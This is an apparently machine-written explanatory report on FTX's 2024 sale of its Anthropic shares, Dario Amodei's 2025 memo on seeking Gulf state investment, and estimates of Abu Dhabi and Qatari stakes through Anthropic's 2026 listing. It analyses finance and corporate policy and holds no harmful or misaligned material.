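# FTX's sale of its Anthropic shares and Gulf state investment in Anthropic

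## How FTX's Anthropic shares were sold and who bought them

In the spring of 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold Anthropic shares to Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates. A Delaware court supervised the sale, which was Abu Dhabi's first known purchase of Anthropic shares. Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that former OpenAI employees founded in early 2021, and its main product is the Claude family of AI models. Its shareholders include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

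### FTX's investment and collapse

Customers traded cryptocurrencies on FTX and kept money and coins on deposit there. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the exchange and a linked trading business, Alameda, from the Bahamas, and spent heavily on stakes in other companies. According to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), he met Anthropic's founders through effective altruism, a movement that encourages some followers to earn a great deal and give it away. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic.

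Accounts differ on when FTX invested in Anthropic. Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) reports that FTX's court filings give 2021, and The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gives the month as October. Anthropic announced the money only in 2022, as part of a $580 million Series B led by Bankman-Fried. The dates could both be right if FTX committed its money in late 2021 and Anthropic completed or announced the deal some months later. This is an inference, but the size of Anthropic's only earlier round supports it. That round, the 2021 Series A, raised $124 million in total, far too little to have included FTX's investment.

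In a funding round such as the Series B, a private company raises money by selling new shares. Anthropic planned to spend the money from this round on large-scale experimental infrastructure. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells its shares and receives the money instead of the company. Each funding round also increases the number of shares, so a shareholder who doesn't buy more ends up with a smaller fraction of the company. FTX began with 13.56 percent, according to Reuters' figures, which implies that Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion at the time. By early 2024, later fundraising, including a $4 billion investment from Amazon, had reduced FTX's stake to 7.84 percent.

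By then FTX had failed. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but the exchange held only a small fraction of the digital assets it owed them. Early on November 11, Bankman-Fried handed control to John J. Ray III, a restructuring executive. Within days nearly all of the group's companies had filed for chapter 11 bankruptcy, which bars creditors from collecting while a US court oversees a plan to pay them. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven criminal counts.

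The main task left for the bankrupt companies, together called the FTX estate, was to turn their assets into cash for customers and other creditors. Much of what Bankman-Fried had bought was worth little. Four businesses had cost more than $1 billion, and the estate sold one of them, LedgerX, for $49.2 million, according to FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which explained the repayment plan to creditors. The Anthropic shares were an exception, selling for a sum equal to roughly a tenth of the approximately $12.8 billion in cash that the estate expected to have when the plan took effect.

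### The court process

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in 2023. Its investment bank, Perella Weinberg, let potential buyers study private information about the stake for several months, then told them in June that the sale was on hold, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023).

On February 2, 2024, the estate tried again, asking the court to approve a procedure for selling all or some of the shares, by auction or privately, without a separate motion and full notice period for each deal. Its lawyers blacked out the price they hoped for, arguing that publishing it would weaken their bargaining position with bidders. They also asked for a quick hearing, saying that shares in young AI companies "can be volatile" (quoted in The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*)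 and that the estate might have little time to act while demand was high.

This was a reasonable position for an estate, though it proved expensive. Customers' claims had a fixed dollar value, set at the crypto prices of November 2022. A fall in Anthropic's value could have left those claims short, while a rise would mostly have paid for interest and other supplements on top of them. Anthropic's valuation reached $183 billion by September 2025, about ten times the figure at which the estate sold, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

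Four former customers objected to the sale. They argued that Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with money embezzled from deposits, so the shares had never belonged to FTX and the estate had no right to sell them. Ownership mattered because a creditor of FTX could claim only the November 2022 value of an account, while an owner of the shares could claim everything they had gained since.

The two sides settled the matter in court on February 22. The customers let the sale go ahead but kept the right to argue later that the proceeds were theirs. McCarter & English's *FTX can cash out $500M investment in AI biz* reports that their lawyer, David Adler, obtained new wording in the order, under which any property interest in the proceeds would attach to the selling company's interest in the master account that all the FTX companies shared. Andrew Dietderich, speaking for the estate, told Judge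 John Dorsey that it already held $6.4 billion in cash and could pay any group of customers who proved ownership. Because the remaining dispute concerned only the proceeds, buyers could take the shares without waiting for its outcome. Dorsey approved the procedure at the hearing, and the order followed on February 23.

### The buyers and the price

On March 22, 2024, Clifton Bay Investments, the FTX company that held the shares, agreed to sell 29,465,891 of them for about $884.1 million, or $30 each. The sale involved 24 buyers and covered two-thirds of the holding, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Anyone who objected had until April 1 to tell the court. The judge approved the sale on April 8, and it closed the same day.

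The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company (ATIC), which bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, owns all of ATIC, according to court filings cited in CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). Jane Street, an American trading firm, bought about 3.3 million shares for $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million for just over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The other buyers accounted for about $240 million of the $884 million total.

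The estate sold the rest about two months later. News of the deal was circulating by June 2, 2024, the date of a post about it on the site of Binance, another crypto exchange. The estate again got $30 a share, selling about 15 million shares for a little over $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought the most, 4.5 million shares for about $135 million. When BeInCrypto reported that more than 20 other funds had joined it, the sale still needed Judge Dorsey's approval.

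The two sales raised about $1.34 billion for shares that had cost $500 million. FTX told its creditors that the March price was a premium of "over 267%" on the original purchase price, which overstates the gain. The roughly 44.5 million shares had cost about $11.20 each, so the March price of $30 was 267 percent of the purchase price, or 167 percent above it.

How large ATIC's purchase looks depends on what one compares it with.

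| Compared with | Size | ATIC's part |
|---|---|---|
| The block sold in March 2024 | 29.5 million shares | 56.6 percent |
| FTX's whole holding | about 44.5 million shares | about 37 percent |
| Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion | $18.4 billion | about 2.7 percent |

The last row uses the valuation that CNBC's sources gave for the sale. Taking 37 percent of the 7.84 percent stake instead gives a slightly higher figure, 2.9 percent of the company. The figures differ because $1.34 billion for 7.84 percent implies a valuation of about $17 billion, which is between the two then in circulation, $15 billion and $18.4 billion. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) includes both. On either calculation, ATIC ended up with a little under 3 percent of Anthropic.

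Later accounts often greatly overstate the size of the purchase. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* says that Anthropic "accepted a buyout of its 8% stake in bankrupt crypto firm FTX" by an Emirati firm. In fact, FTX held the stake in Anthropic, and the Emirati firm bought little more than a third of it. The smaller exaggeration that ATIC bought most of FTX's stake probably comes from the March filing. ATIC did buy most of the shares in that filing, but FTX had not yet sold its other 15 million.

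### Where the money went

Anthropic received none of the $1.34 billion because this was a secondary sale of shares that Bankman-Fried had bought from it years earlier. Abu Dhabi's ATIC became a shareholder, but its $500 million went to the FTX estate, into what Dietderich called "blended unsegregated accounts", and from there to FTX's creditors.

On March 25 the estate revised its notice to the court so that it could release Anthropic from legal claims as part of the sale. Such a release can be valuable, because the estate was trying to recover $700 million from the venture capital company K5 Global, its owners and a related firm, and about $292 million from the former owners of Embed, a business FTX had bought. The release alone does not show whether the estate had a serious claim against Anthropic, but after the sale the company had less reason to worry about one.

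In September 2025, Bloomberg wrote that Anthropic "had previously ignored" Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital, although a company belonging to Mubadala had held Anthropic shares for more than a year. The difference between the two kinds of sale also explains this. Bloomberg was writing about a $13 billion funding round in which Qatar's fund bought new shares. Amodei had told staff that July that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment of this kind, which would give the company money to spend.

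### Who was allowed to buy

Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge any potential buyer of the estate's shares, but took no part in the talks with bidders, according to CNBC's sources. No public document sets out the terms of this right, though it is consistent with the estate's earlier statement that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale. The same sources said the shares on offer were non-voting class B shares.

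Anthropic's founders told the bankers that they would not accept Saudi money, and one source said that executives had cited national security. The founders did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala. The shares belonged to the estate, and Anthropic reportedly had only the power to object. The Block therefore overstated the company's role when it wrote, in its summary of the CNBC story, that Anthropic was considering selling the stake to sovereign wealth funds.

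CNBC's account relies on unnamed sources, and only one of them gave the national security explanation. Anthropic and Perella Weinberg declined to comment. Still, the sources seem to have known the deal well. CNBC published on March 22, the day the estate signed with ATIC. Its sources expected the sale to close within a couple of weeks, and it closed 17 days later. Their accuracy about the timing makes the reported Saudi exclusion more believable, but it does not confirm the motive.

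CNBC offered some possible reasons of its own, separate from anything Anthropic's executives said. One was that AI has military as well as civilian uses, and so is of interest to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk. This is a reason to be careful with any foreign state, Abu Dhabi as much as Riyadh, so it cannot by itself explain why one was acceptable and the other was not.

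A second suggestion was that Saudi Arabia had been "warming to China". That could justify different treatment if the Saudi government was closer to Beijing than the Emirati government was, or less willing to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, but CNBC did not compare the two on either point. The third was the kingdom's human rights record, especially the killing of the *Washington Post* journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The Khashoggi case does distinguish Saudi Arabia from the UAE, but it is primarily a moral and reputational reason for treating them differently. Anyone making a security argument from it would also have to show that a government capable of such an act would misuse a stake in an AI company, and explain how it could do so with non-voting shares.

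The terms of the sale make it difficult to justify refusing Saudi Arabia while accepting Mubadala. If a non-voting holding of less than 3 percent gives its owner no useful power, it would have been as harmless in Saudi hands as in Emirati ones, and security was a poor reason to refuse a Saudi buyer. If such a holding is useful, for example because it brings access to executives or an advantage in the next funding round, then Abu Dhabi acquired that too, and the case for accepting Mubadala depends on some difference between the two governments or their funds.

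Such differences may well exist. American reviewers might have cleared one fund's earlier purchases, or one fund might have given assurances about technology that a rival had not. A fund's size could also matter. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had more than $900 billion in assets and was discussing a $40 billion AI fund with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so a small first stake might have led to much larger offers that would be harder to turn down. Anthropic's executives may also have known things about either government that they could not discuss. The distinction may have been sound, but CNBC's sources mentioned none of these considerations, so the public evidence does not establish that it was.

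## Dario Amodei's 2025 memo on taking Gulf investment

In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in an internal Slack message that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to July 20, sixteen months after ATIC agreed to buy its shares in Anthropic. WIRED obtained the message, and other outlets quoted it widely. Amodei argued for taking the money but also listed several objections. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar.

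### Rivals in the Gulf

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, already had Gulf backing. In January 2025 it had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project whose funders included MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment firm. MGX had launched a year earlier with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. GZERO Media, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that MGX was about to receive another $50 billion from Emirati sources to spend on AI. Anthropic had just raised $3.5 billion in its latest round, about a fourteenth of that amount.

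The UAE was also planning a 5-gigawatt data center. Anthropic was not part of the American business delegation that went to Riyadh in May 2025.

### The argument

Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". Without it, he wrote, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the few companies with the most capable models. He assumed that Anthropic should be there, and gave a reason in a podcast interview that aired ten days later (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which it adopts a safety practice and other companies copy it, and that it helps to be "a powerful commercial competitor". His argument for taking Gulf investment therefore depends on the claim that Anthropic's place at the frontier makes AI safer.

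He then distinguished money from the AI supply chain, meaning advanced chips and the large chip clusters that companies use to train models. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei thought it "dangerous" to hand these to "authoritarian governments". He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment from Gulf countries", which would give a government a share of Anthropic's profits but no hardware. He was also happy to sell to Gulf customers, calling this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy.

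Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East", and wrote that attempts to prevent it had failed. This is a collective action problem, which gives Anthropic a reason not to abstain alone. Suppose every leading American developer would prefer that none of them took Gulf money. None would fall behind if all refused, but if only Anthropic refused, Gulf funds could invest in its rivals instead, so Gulf governments would lose little and Anthropic would have less to spend. Each company would then do better by taking the money whatever the others did, and only a rule that bound all of them would change that.

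### The costs he conceded

Amodei accepted that the money would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. That is true of almost any large company, but most critics would not need so strict a principle. They can accept that a few bad people will profit from Anthropic and still object when it invites an authoritarian government to become a part-owner.

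He also conceded that Gulf investors would gain "some soft power" (The Intercept, *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, 2026). He meant the influence an investor has over a company that hopes to get more of the investor's money later. Another drawback was the erosion of standards, since each such deal makes the next one easier to defend.

Finally, Amodei expected people to call Anthropic hypocritical, and treated this as a "Comms Headache". He wrote that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy" and also "very stupid", with "a poor understanding of substantive issues". His answer to the charge is not this insult but the distinction between money and the supply chain, so his defense depends on how strong that distinction is.

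### How much Anthropic needed the money

In the July interview, Amodei seemed much less worried about capital. Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion by then, and he said it could compete with companies that had $100 billion "because of the talent density". His pitch to investors had long been that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion. He also said its data centers were growing at roughly the same scale as its rivals'.

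This is in some tension with the memo but doesn't flatly contradict it, because Amodei had told staff only that it would be "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without Gulf money. The interview also helps explain why he wanted so much. He gave an example, with invented figures, in which each model earns twice what it cost to train but the next one costs ten times as much. A company that spends $1 billion on a model in 2024 earns $2 billion from it in 2025, while spending $10 billion on its successor. If the example is extended by a year, the company earns $20 billion and spends $100 billion on training. Outside investors would have to cover the $80 billion difference, and few of them could supply that much.

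The example is evidence that Anthropic needed capital, but other investors might have provided it. The law firm Fenwick, which represented the lead investor in the $3.5 billion round of early 2025, lists nine participants, including Fidelity and Jane Street, which had both bought shares from FTX. None of the nine is a Gulf state fund, though the round also had investors whom Fenwick does not name. Anthropic could evidently raise billions elsewhere. It is less clear whether it could have raised tens of billions, and on what terms. Amodei also had reasons to shade both of his accounts, since he was defending the company's prospects on the podcast and an unpopular decision on Slack.

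### Favoring a limit and acting without one

Someone can consistently want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone. A politician can vote to cap campaign donations and keep accepting large ones until the cap passes, because refusing them would mostly help opponents. In a related point about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) argues that a person who weighs a good general rule against a bad immediate outcome is thinking clearly and is not a hypocrite.

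But the politician's defense is stronger if he has worked to pass the cap, and weaker if his own fundraising makes it less likely to pass. Anthropic has campaigned hard on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee after Qatar's fund had invested, stressed access to advanced chips and asked whether companies would build powerful AI in democracies or in authoritarian states. In a policy paper the following May, Anthropic (2026) warned against loosening the limits on Chinese firms' access to computing power. No comparable public campaign by Anthropic for limits on Gulf investment is known. The company has therefore been consistent about chips, but there is less evidence that it tried to stop the race for Gulf money before joining it.

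The "race to the top" raises another difficulty. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments that tighten as models become more capable. Amodei said in the interview that people at other companies then used its example to persuade their own leaders. If Anthropic's example has that much influence, publicly refusing Gulf money might also have influenced other companies.

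The best reply is that a rival loses little by copying a safety policy, whereas if Anthropic refuses Gulf money, more of it is left for any rival that does not also refuse. This is a good reason to doubt that other companies would have followed Anthropic in abstaining. It also means that acceptance spreads easily, particularly when the company best known for its warnings about authoritarian AI accepts too. Amodei's concession about standards may therefore be one of the larger downsides on his list.

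### The 2024 essay

Critics contrasted the memo with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the essay, Amodei wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate," so democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians" and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the passage and presents the memo as a shift away from it.

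The essay's proposal is closer to the memo than this suggests. Amodei called for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep "key resources like chips and semiconductor equipment" from its adversaries. He did not list shares in AI companies among those resources. Scaling up quickly also takes a great deal of money, and if Gulf funds pay for data centers in the United States, they are helping the coalition do that.

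The memo fits the first half of the essay's strategy fairly well but is harder to reconcile with the second. Amodei wanted the coalition to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". A Gulf fund that buys Anthropic shares gets some of those benefits as profits and gives cash in return. The purchase also does nothing for people living under these governments, and by Amodei's own account it makes their rulers richer. He argued to his staff that Anthropic needed the capital. A defender could also argue that financial ties draw the Gulf states toward the United States and away from China, which would fit the essay's aim of isolating the worst adversaries, but that was not the case he made to them.

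Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, drew a harsher conclusion in The Intercept. He said that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership suggests Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments come more from "a cynical policy position" than from sincere concern for democracy. He may be right, but a sincere person who thought falling behind OpenAI or China was worse would have made the same choice. The holding shows that Anthropic will compromise its opposition to authoritarian governments in exchange for investment, but it is weak evidence about what Amodei believes.

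### Whether the line can hold

An argument from competition has no clear limit. If Anthropic may take Gulf money because others will take it anyway, it could build a data center in Abu Dhabi for the same reason. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety commitments do, and reports finding no clear account of when the company would stop scaling.

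Amodei named the supply chain as a limit, which is sensible because a government can seize chips on its own territory, but owning a few percent of a company doesn't let it seize the computers that company uses in the United States. He had applied a similar principle to an earlier investor, Sam Bankman-Fried. Amodei said in the interview that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board, having heard that Bankman-Fried was hard to work with. Those terms denied Bankman-Fried formal power but didn't determine who would own the shares later, and many of them ended up with Abu Dhabi.

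Anthropic is most likely to cross the limit when the next investment depends on doing so. Suppose a Gulf fund invests once without conditions, and Anthropic then signs computing contracts expecting the fund to invest again. If the fund asks for a local data center before the next round, refusing would harm Anthropic more than it would have at the start. Amodei's reasoning that staying at the frontier is much harder without this capital would then count in favor of agreeing.

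Anthropic has ways to protect itself. A shareholder cannot take back money it has already paid for new shares, and a company with many willing investors can do without any one of them. The danger therefore grows with the proportion of future funding that Anthropic expects from the Gulf. A public cap on that proportion would make the limit more credible, as would a promise to disclose any request for a data center.

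Money and hardware are also less separate than the memo implies, because a state can spend its profits from Anthropic on its own chips and data centers. This probably matters little in practice. Qatar's fund alone had $524 billion in September 2025, according to Bloomberg, and US export controls on advanced chips are likely to constrain a government that rich more than a lack of money would.

Amodei's wording has softened somewhat since the July 2025 memo, which made it a condition of doing business in the Gulf that Anthropic build no data centers there. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, lists non-democratic countries with large data centers as a danger because their governments could expropriate the machines, though it ranks them below China. In a note, he granted that there are "some arguments" for building large data centers in such countries, especially if companies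 from democracies control them, and that only very large ones pose much risk. "On balance," he wrote, "caution is warranted". This leaves more room for exceptions than the memo's condition, but the essay is about the whole industry and the memo is about Anthropic, so Anthropic's rule may not have changed.

### Whether the policy was reversed

TechRepublic called the plan an "ethical reversal", and Tangermann called it "a major reversal". The American Bazaar wrote that Anthropic had previously avoided funding from authoritarian governments, but there is little evidence of such a general policy. The only documented refusal, in 2024, concerned Saudi Arabia. In the same sale, Anthropic's founders raised no objection to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, which a rule against authoritarian money would also have excluded.

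The memo nonetheless announced that Anthropic would now ask Gulf governments for money, which it would spend and perhaps later seek more of. In 2024 it had only allowed a sale between two other parties. Raising new money created a risk of soft power in Amodei's sense, because Anthropic could come to rely on its investors' funding. ATIC's purchase of shares from FTX had barely created this risk, because Anthropic received no money from the sale.

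The case for a reversal would be stronger if it involved Saudi Arabia, which the memo's plan did not include. In October 2025 Amodei toured the Middle East and met MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, to discuss raising more capital, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). He and other executives also met political and business leaders in Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The headline of an Investing.com report, *Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025), implies that some of those meetings were also about funding, but the report describes their purpose as strengthening relationships. Anthropic was evidently willing to deal with Saudi leaders by then, but that is a smaller step than accepting Saudi investment.

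## What Gulf state funds have bought since, and how much they own

Qatar was the first Gulf state to invest new money in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), joined a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, two months after Amodei's memo. Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led a larger round the following February, and both funds invested again before Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

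| Date | Share sale | Valuation | Gulf state investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion round | $183 billion | QIA took part |
| February 2026 | $30 billion round | $380 billion | MGX co-led |
| May 2026 | $65 billion round | $965 billion | MGX and QIA took part |
| November 2026 | Listing at $83 a share | $1.1 to $1.5 trillion, depending on the share count | MGX bought more |

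None of the amounts the two funds invested has been disclosed. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes MGX's part in the last three sales and cites Bloomberg as the source for MGX's purchase at the listing.

Anthropic received all the money from the three funding rounds and reported receiving about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid in the listing (Anthropic, 2026), where a few existing shareholders also sold stock. It raised another $26 billion at the listing price by selling non-voting shares privately. The buyers were seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and no Gulf fund took part.

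Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in a single week, more than the $100 billion that Amodei had thought was available in the Middle East. It can evidently now raise very large sums elsewhere. This is weaker evidence that it could have done so in July 2025, when it was a private company with revenue of about $1.4 billion a quarter, compared with $17 billion by the time of the listing.

No public source shows a Saudi state fund among Anthropic's investors, though the evidence is indirect. *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), a short Semafor report from June, lists MGX and QIA as investors in Anthropic. It mentions Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, only as an investor in Elon Musk's xAI. A small Saudi holding, or one held through a venture capital fund, could have gone unreported. Anthropic also has much less say over its shareholders now that it is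 listed on Nasdaq. In 2024 its founders told FTX's bankers they would not accept Saudi money, but a Saudi fund can now buy shares without asking them.

### MGX's stakes in rival developers

MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, has invested in most parts of the AI industry. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target, and had by then invested in 14 companies. Varghese does not specify which MGX vehicle holds the Anthropic shares. If it is this fund, some of the profit belongs to investors other than Abu Dhabi.

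MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, adding to its original investment there for the fifth time. It also joined a $20 billion round for xAI and has invested in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, which leases out computing capacity. It bought Aligned Data Centers with partners, and it plans a large computing campus in France with the AI developer Mistral.

One argument for taking Gulf money is that refusing it would leave more for Anthropic's competitors. MGX financed those competitors anyway. The argument could still hold, because a fund has limited money and a dollar spent on Anthropic shares cannot be spent on OpenAI's. But accepting MGX as an investor gave Anthropic little advantage over rivals that were taking money from the same fund.

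### The value of the company

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, 17 percent above the listing price. The next day they fell 9 percent, to roughly $88.

Press reports of Anthropic's total value look inconsistent. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the first day's closing price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put the company at $1.6 trillion at the end of the week, even though the price had fallen by then. The two figures probably count different shares.

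The smaller figure matches the shares that already exist. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6 percent of the company. That implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.29 trillion at $97.17 each. *Fortune*'s valuation of $1.5 trillion at the $83 listing price implies about 18 billion shares. The extra shares are probably ones that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options or to lenders whose notes convert into stock. Amazon's notes alone could become about 1.5 billion shares.

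### How large MGX's stake is

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's Anthropic stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the November 19 close, meaning the stake was worth about $20 billion more than MGX had paid for it.

This sets a minimum for MGX's stake. If MGX had paid nothing, $20 billion would equal the value of about 206 million shares at $97.17 each, which is 1.5 percent of the 13.3 billion shares in existence, or 1.1 percent of the wider count of 18 billion.

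MGX did pay, so it must own more than that, and how much more depends on its average price. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a price of $589.01 a share for the May 2026 round, or $58.90 after Anthropic's later ten-for-one split. The May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before the new money came in, and the February round valued it at $380 billion. If Anthropic issued few shares between the two rounds, a February share cost about $25, adjusted for the split.

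| Assumed average price | Shares | Total cost | Part of existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the minimum) | 206 million | $0 | 1.5 percent |
| $25, the estimated February price | 277 million | $6.9 billion | 2.1 percent |
| $58.90, the May price | 523 million | $30.8 billion | 3.9 percent |

The last row is unlikely because MGX would have had to spend the equivalent of more than 60 percent of its $49 billion fund on one company. The spokesperson also said that buying over several rounds had kept MGX's average entry valuation attractive, which suggests that it bought many of its shares before May. A stake of around 2 percent is the best guess, and anything from 1.5 to 3 percent would be unsurprising.

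At 2 percent, MGX's holding would be about as large as those of the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, which Dina puts at $25 billion each. But MGX would have supplied only $6.9 billion, or 3 percent, of the roughly $226 billion that Anthropic raised through the four share sales in the first table and the private placement.

QIA has not published a comparable figure, but its stake is probably smaller. It probably owns less than 1 percent of Anthropic, unless it took an unusually large part of the September 2025 round. All the investors in that round together bought about 7 percent of the company. If QIA supplied a tenth of the money, it got 0.7 percent, and later share issues have reduced that. Its May purchase would add little unless it was very large, since each $1 billion invested at $58.90 a share bought only 0.13 percent of the shares that now exist.

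### What the FTX shares became

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares for $30 each, but that price cannot be compared directly with $97.17 because Anthropic has since split its stock. It split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on September 17, 2026, according to a notice on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The estate had sold class B shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public filing for the listing, describes no such class, so those shares presumably became Class A or Class N stock before the split.

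On that basis, FTX's buyers paid the equivalent of $3 a share, and their shares were worth about 32 times as much at the close of the first day of trading. ATIC's 16.7 million shares would have become 166.6 million. If ATIC kept them all, the stake it bought for $500 million was worth $13.8 billion at the listing price and $16.2 billion at the close.

The Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani's investment provides a check on this. His company, DAMAC, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The day after the listing, Sajwani told CNBC that his Anthropic stake was worth around $3 billion.

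The shares from FTX account for only about half of the $3 billion. After the split they would number 16.7 million, worth $1.6 billion at $97.17 each. Sajwani has bought more in every funding round since, so the $3 billion includes more than the growth of his original $50 million. *Forbes* estimates the whole stake at $1.9 billion, with nearly three-quarters of it from FTX. Three-quarters would be about $1.4 billion, which matches the value of 16.7 million shares at the listing price. Without the split, his FTX shares would have been worth just $162 million, so a ten-for-one split fits much better.

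ATIC bought in the estate's first sale and spent ten times as much as Sajwani, so it has at least as good a claim to be the first notable investor from the region, although Gulf News gives Sajwani that description. Sajwani is a private investor, and his shares are not part of any state's holding.

Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that Jane Street had spent $1.34 billion on the shares, but that was the total from all the buyers. The $35 billion in the title still provides a second check, because it is close to what FTX's whole holding, about 445 million shares after the split, would have fetched at $78 a share, the top of the price range then proposed for the listing.

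At the close of the first day of trading, those 445 million shares were worth about $43 billion, roughly $42 billion more than the estate received. Bankman-Fried has criticized the administrators for selling.

FTX's customers did not lose $42 billion, because their claims were fixed in dollars. In a chapter 11 bankruptcy, whatever is left after creditors are paid in full with interest ordinarily goes to the company's shareholders. If FTX had kept the shares, creditors would also have had to wait until late 2026 for part of their money and risk Anthropic failing.

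Early shareholders have gained less than the rise in Anthropic's valuation suggests. The company is worth about 70 times the $18.4 billion at which CNBC's sources valued it in 2024, but each share is worth 32 times as much, because Anthropic has issued many new shares since. Those new shares would also have reduced the stake ATIC bought from a little under 3 percent of the company in 2024 to about 1.25 percent now.

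### Whether ATIC still owns its shares

No public source confirms whether ATIC kept its shares, sold them or transferred them to MGX. A transfer is plausible because Mubadala owns ATIC and co-founded MGX, and because MGX already had a stake in Anthropic when it co-led the February 2026 round. Varghese does not explain where that stake came from, and MGX could equally have bought it from another shareholder or in an earlier round.

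MGX's reported $20 billion gain is consistent with ATIC having transferred its shares to MGX. If MGX took them over at the price ATIC paid, they would account for $15.7 billion of the gain, and MGX could have made the other $4.3 billion by investing about $1.5 billion at the February price. To make the same gain without ATIC's shares, MGX would have needed to invest nearly $7 billion at that price, almost a quarter of the $30 billion round it co-led. But MGX may have bought its earlier stake cheaply from someone else, in which case it would have needed to invest much less in February.

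Grigera Naón's article, however, implies that ATIC still held its shares. Three days before the listing, it described a Mubadala-linked vehicle as one of the FTX buyers "poised to share in the windfall". But the article seems to rely on the 2024 list of buyers and misreports Jane Street's purchase, so it is weak evidence about who owned the shares in 2026.

If ATIC kept its 1.25 percent and MGX separately owns about 2 percent, Abu Dhabi's companies together hold over 3 percent of Anthropic. If MGX took over ATIC's shares at cost, the total could be as low as 1.7 percent. Mubadala files a quarterly list of its US-listed shares with American regulators. The list for the end of 2026, due in February 2027, may show whether Mubadala still has its own stake.

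## What influence a state shareholder could have over Anthropic

A shareholder can influence a company through votes, a board seat, access to private information, or the company's hope of further investment. Anthropic's share structure leaves outside investors with almost no voting power. Their access to information depends on contracts, and the influence they gain from the prospect of investing more depends on how much Anthropic needs capital. There is less public evidence about these last two than about voting power.

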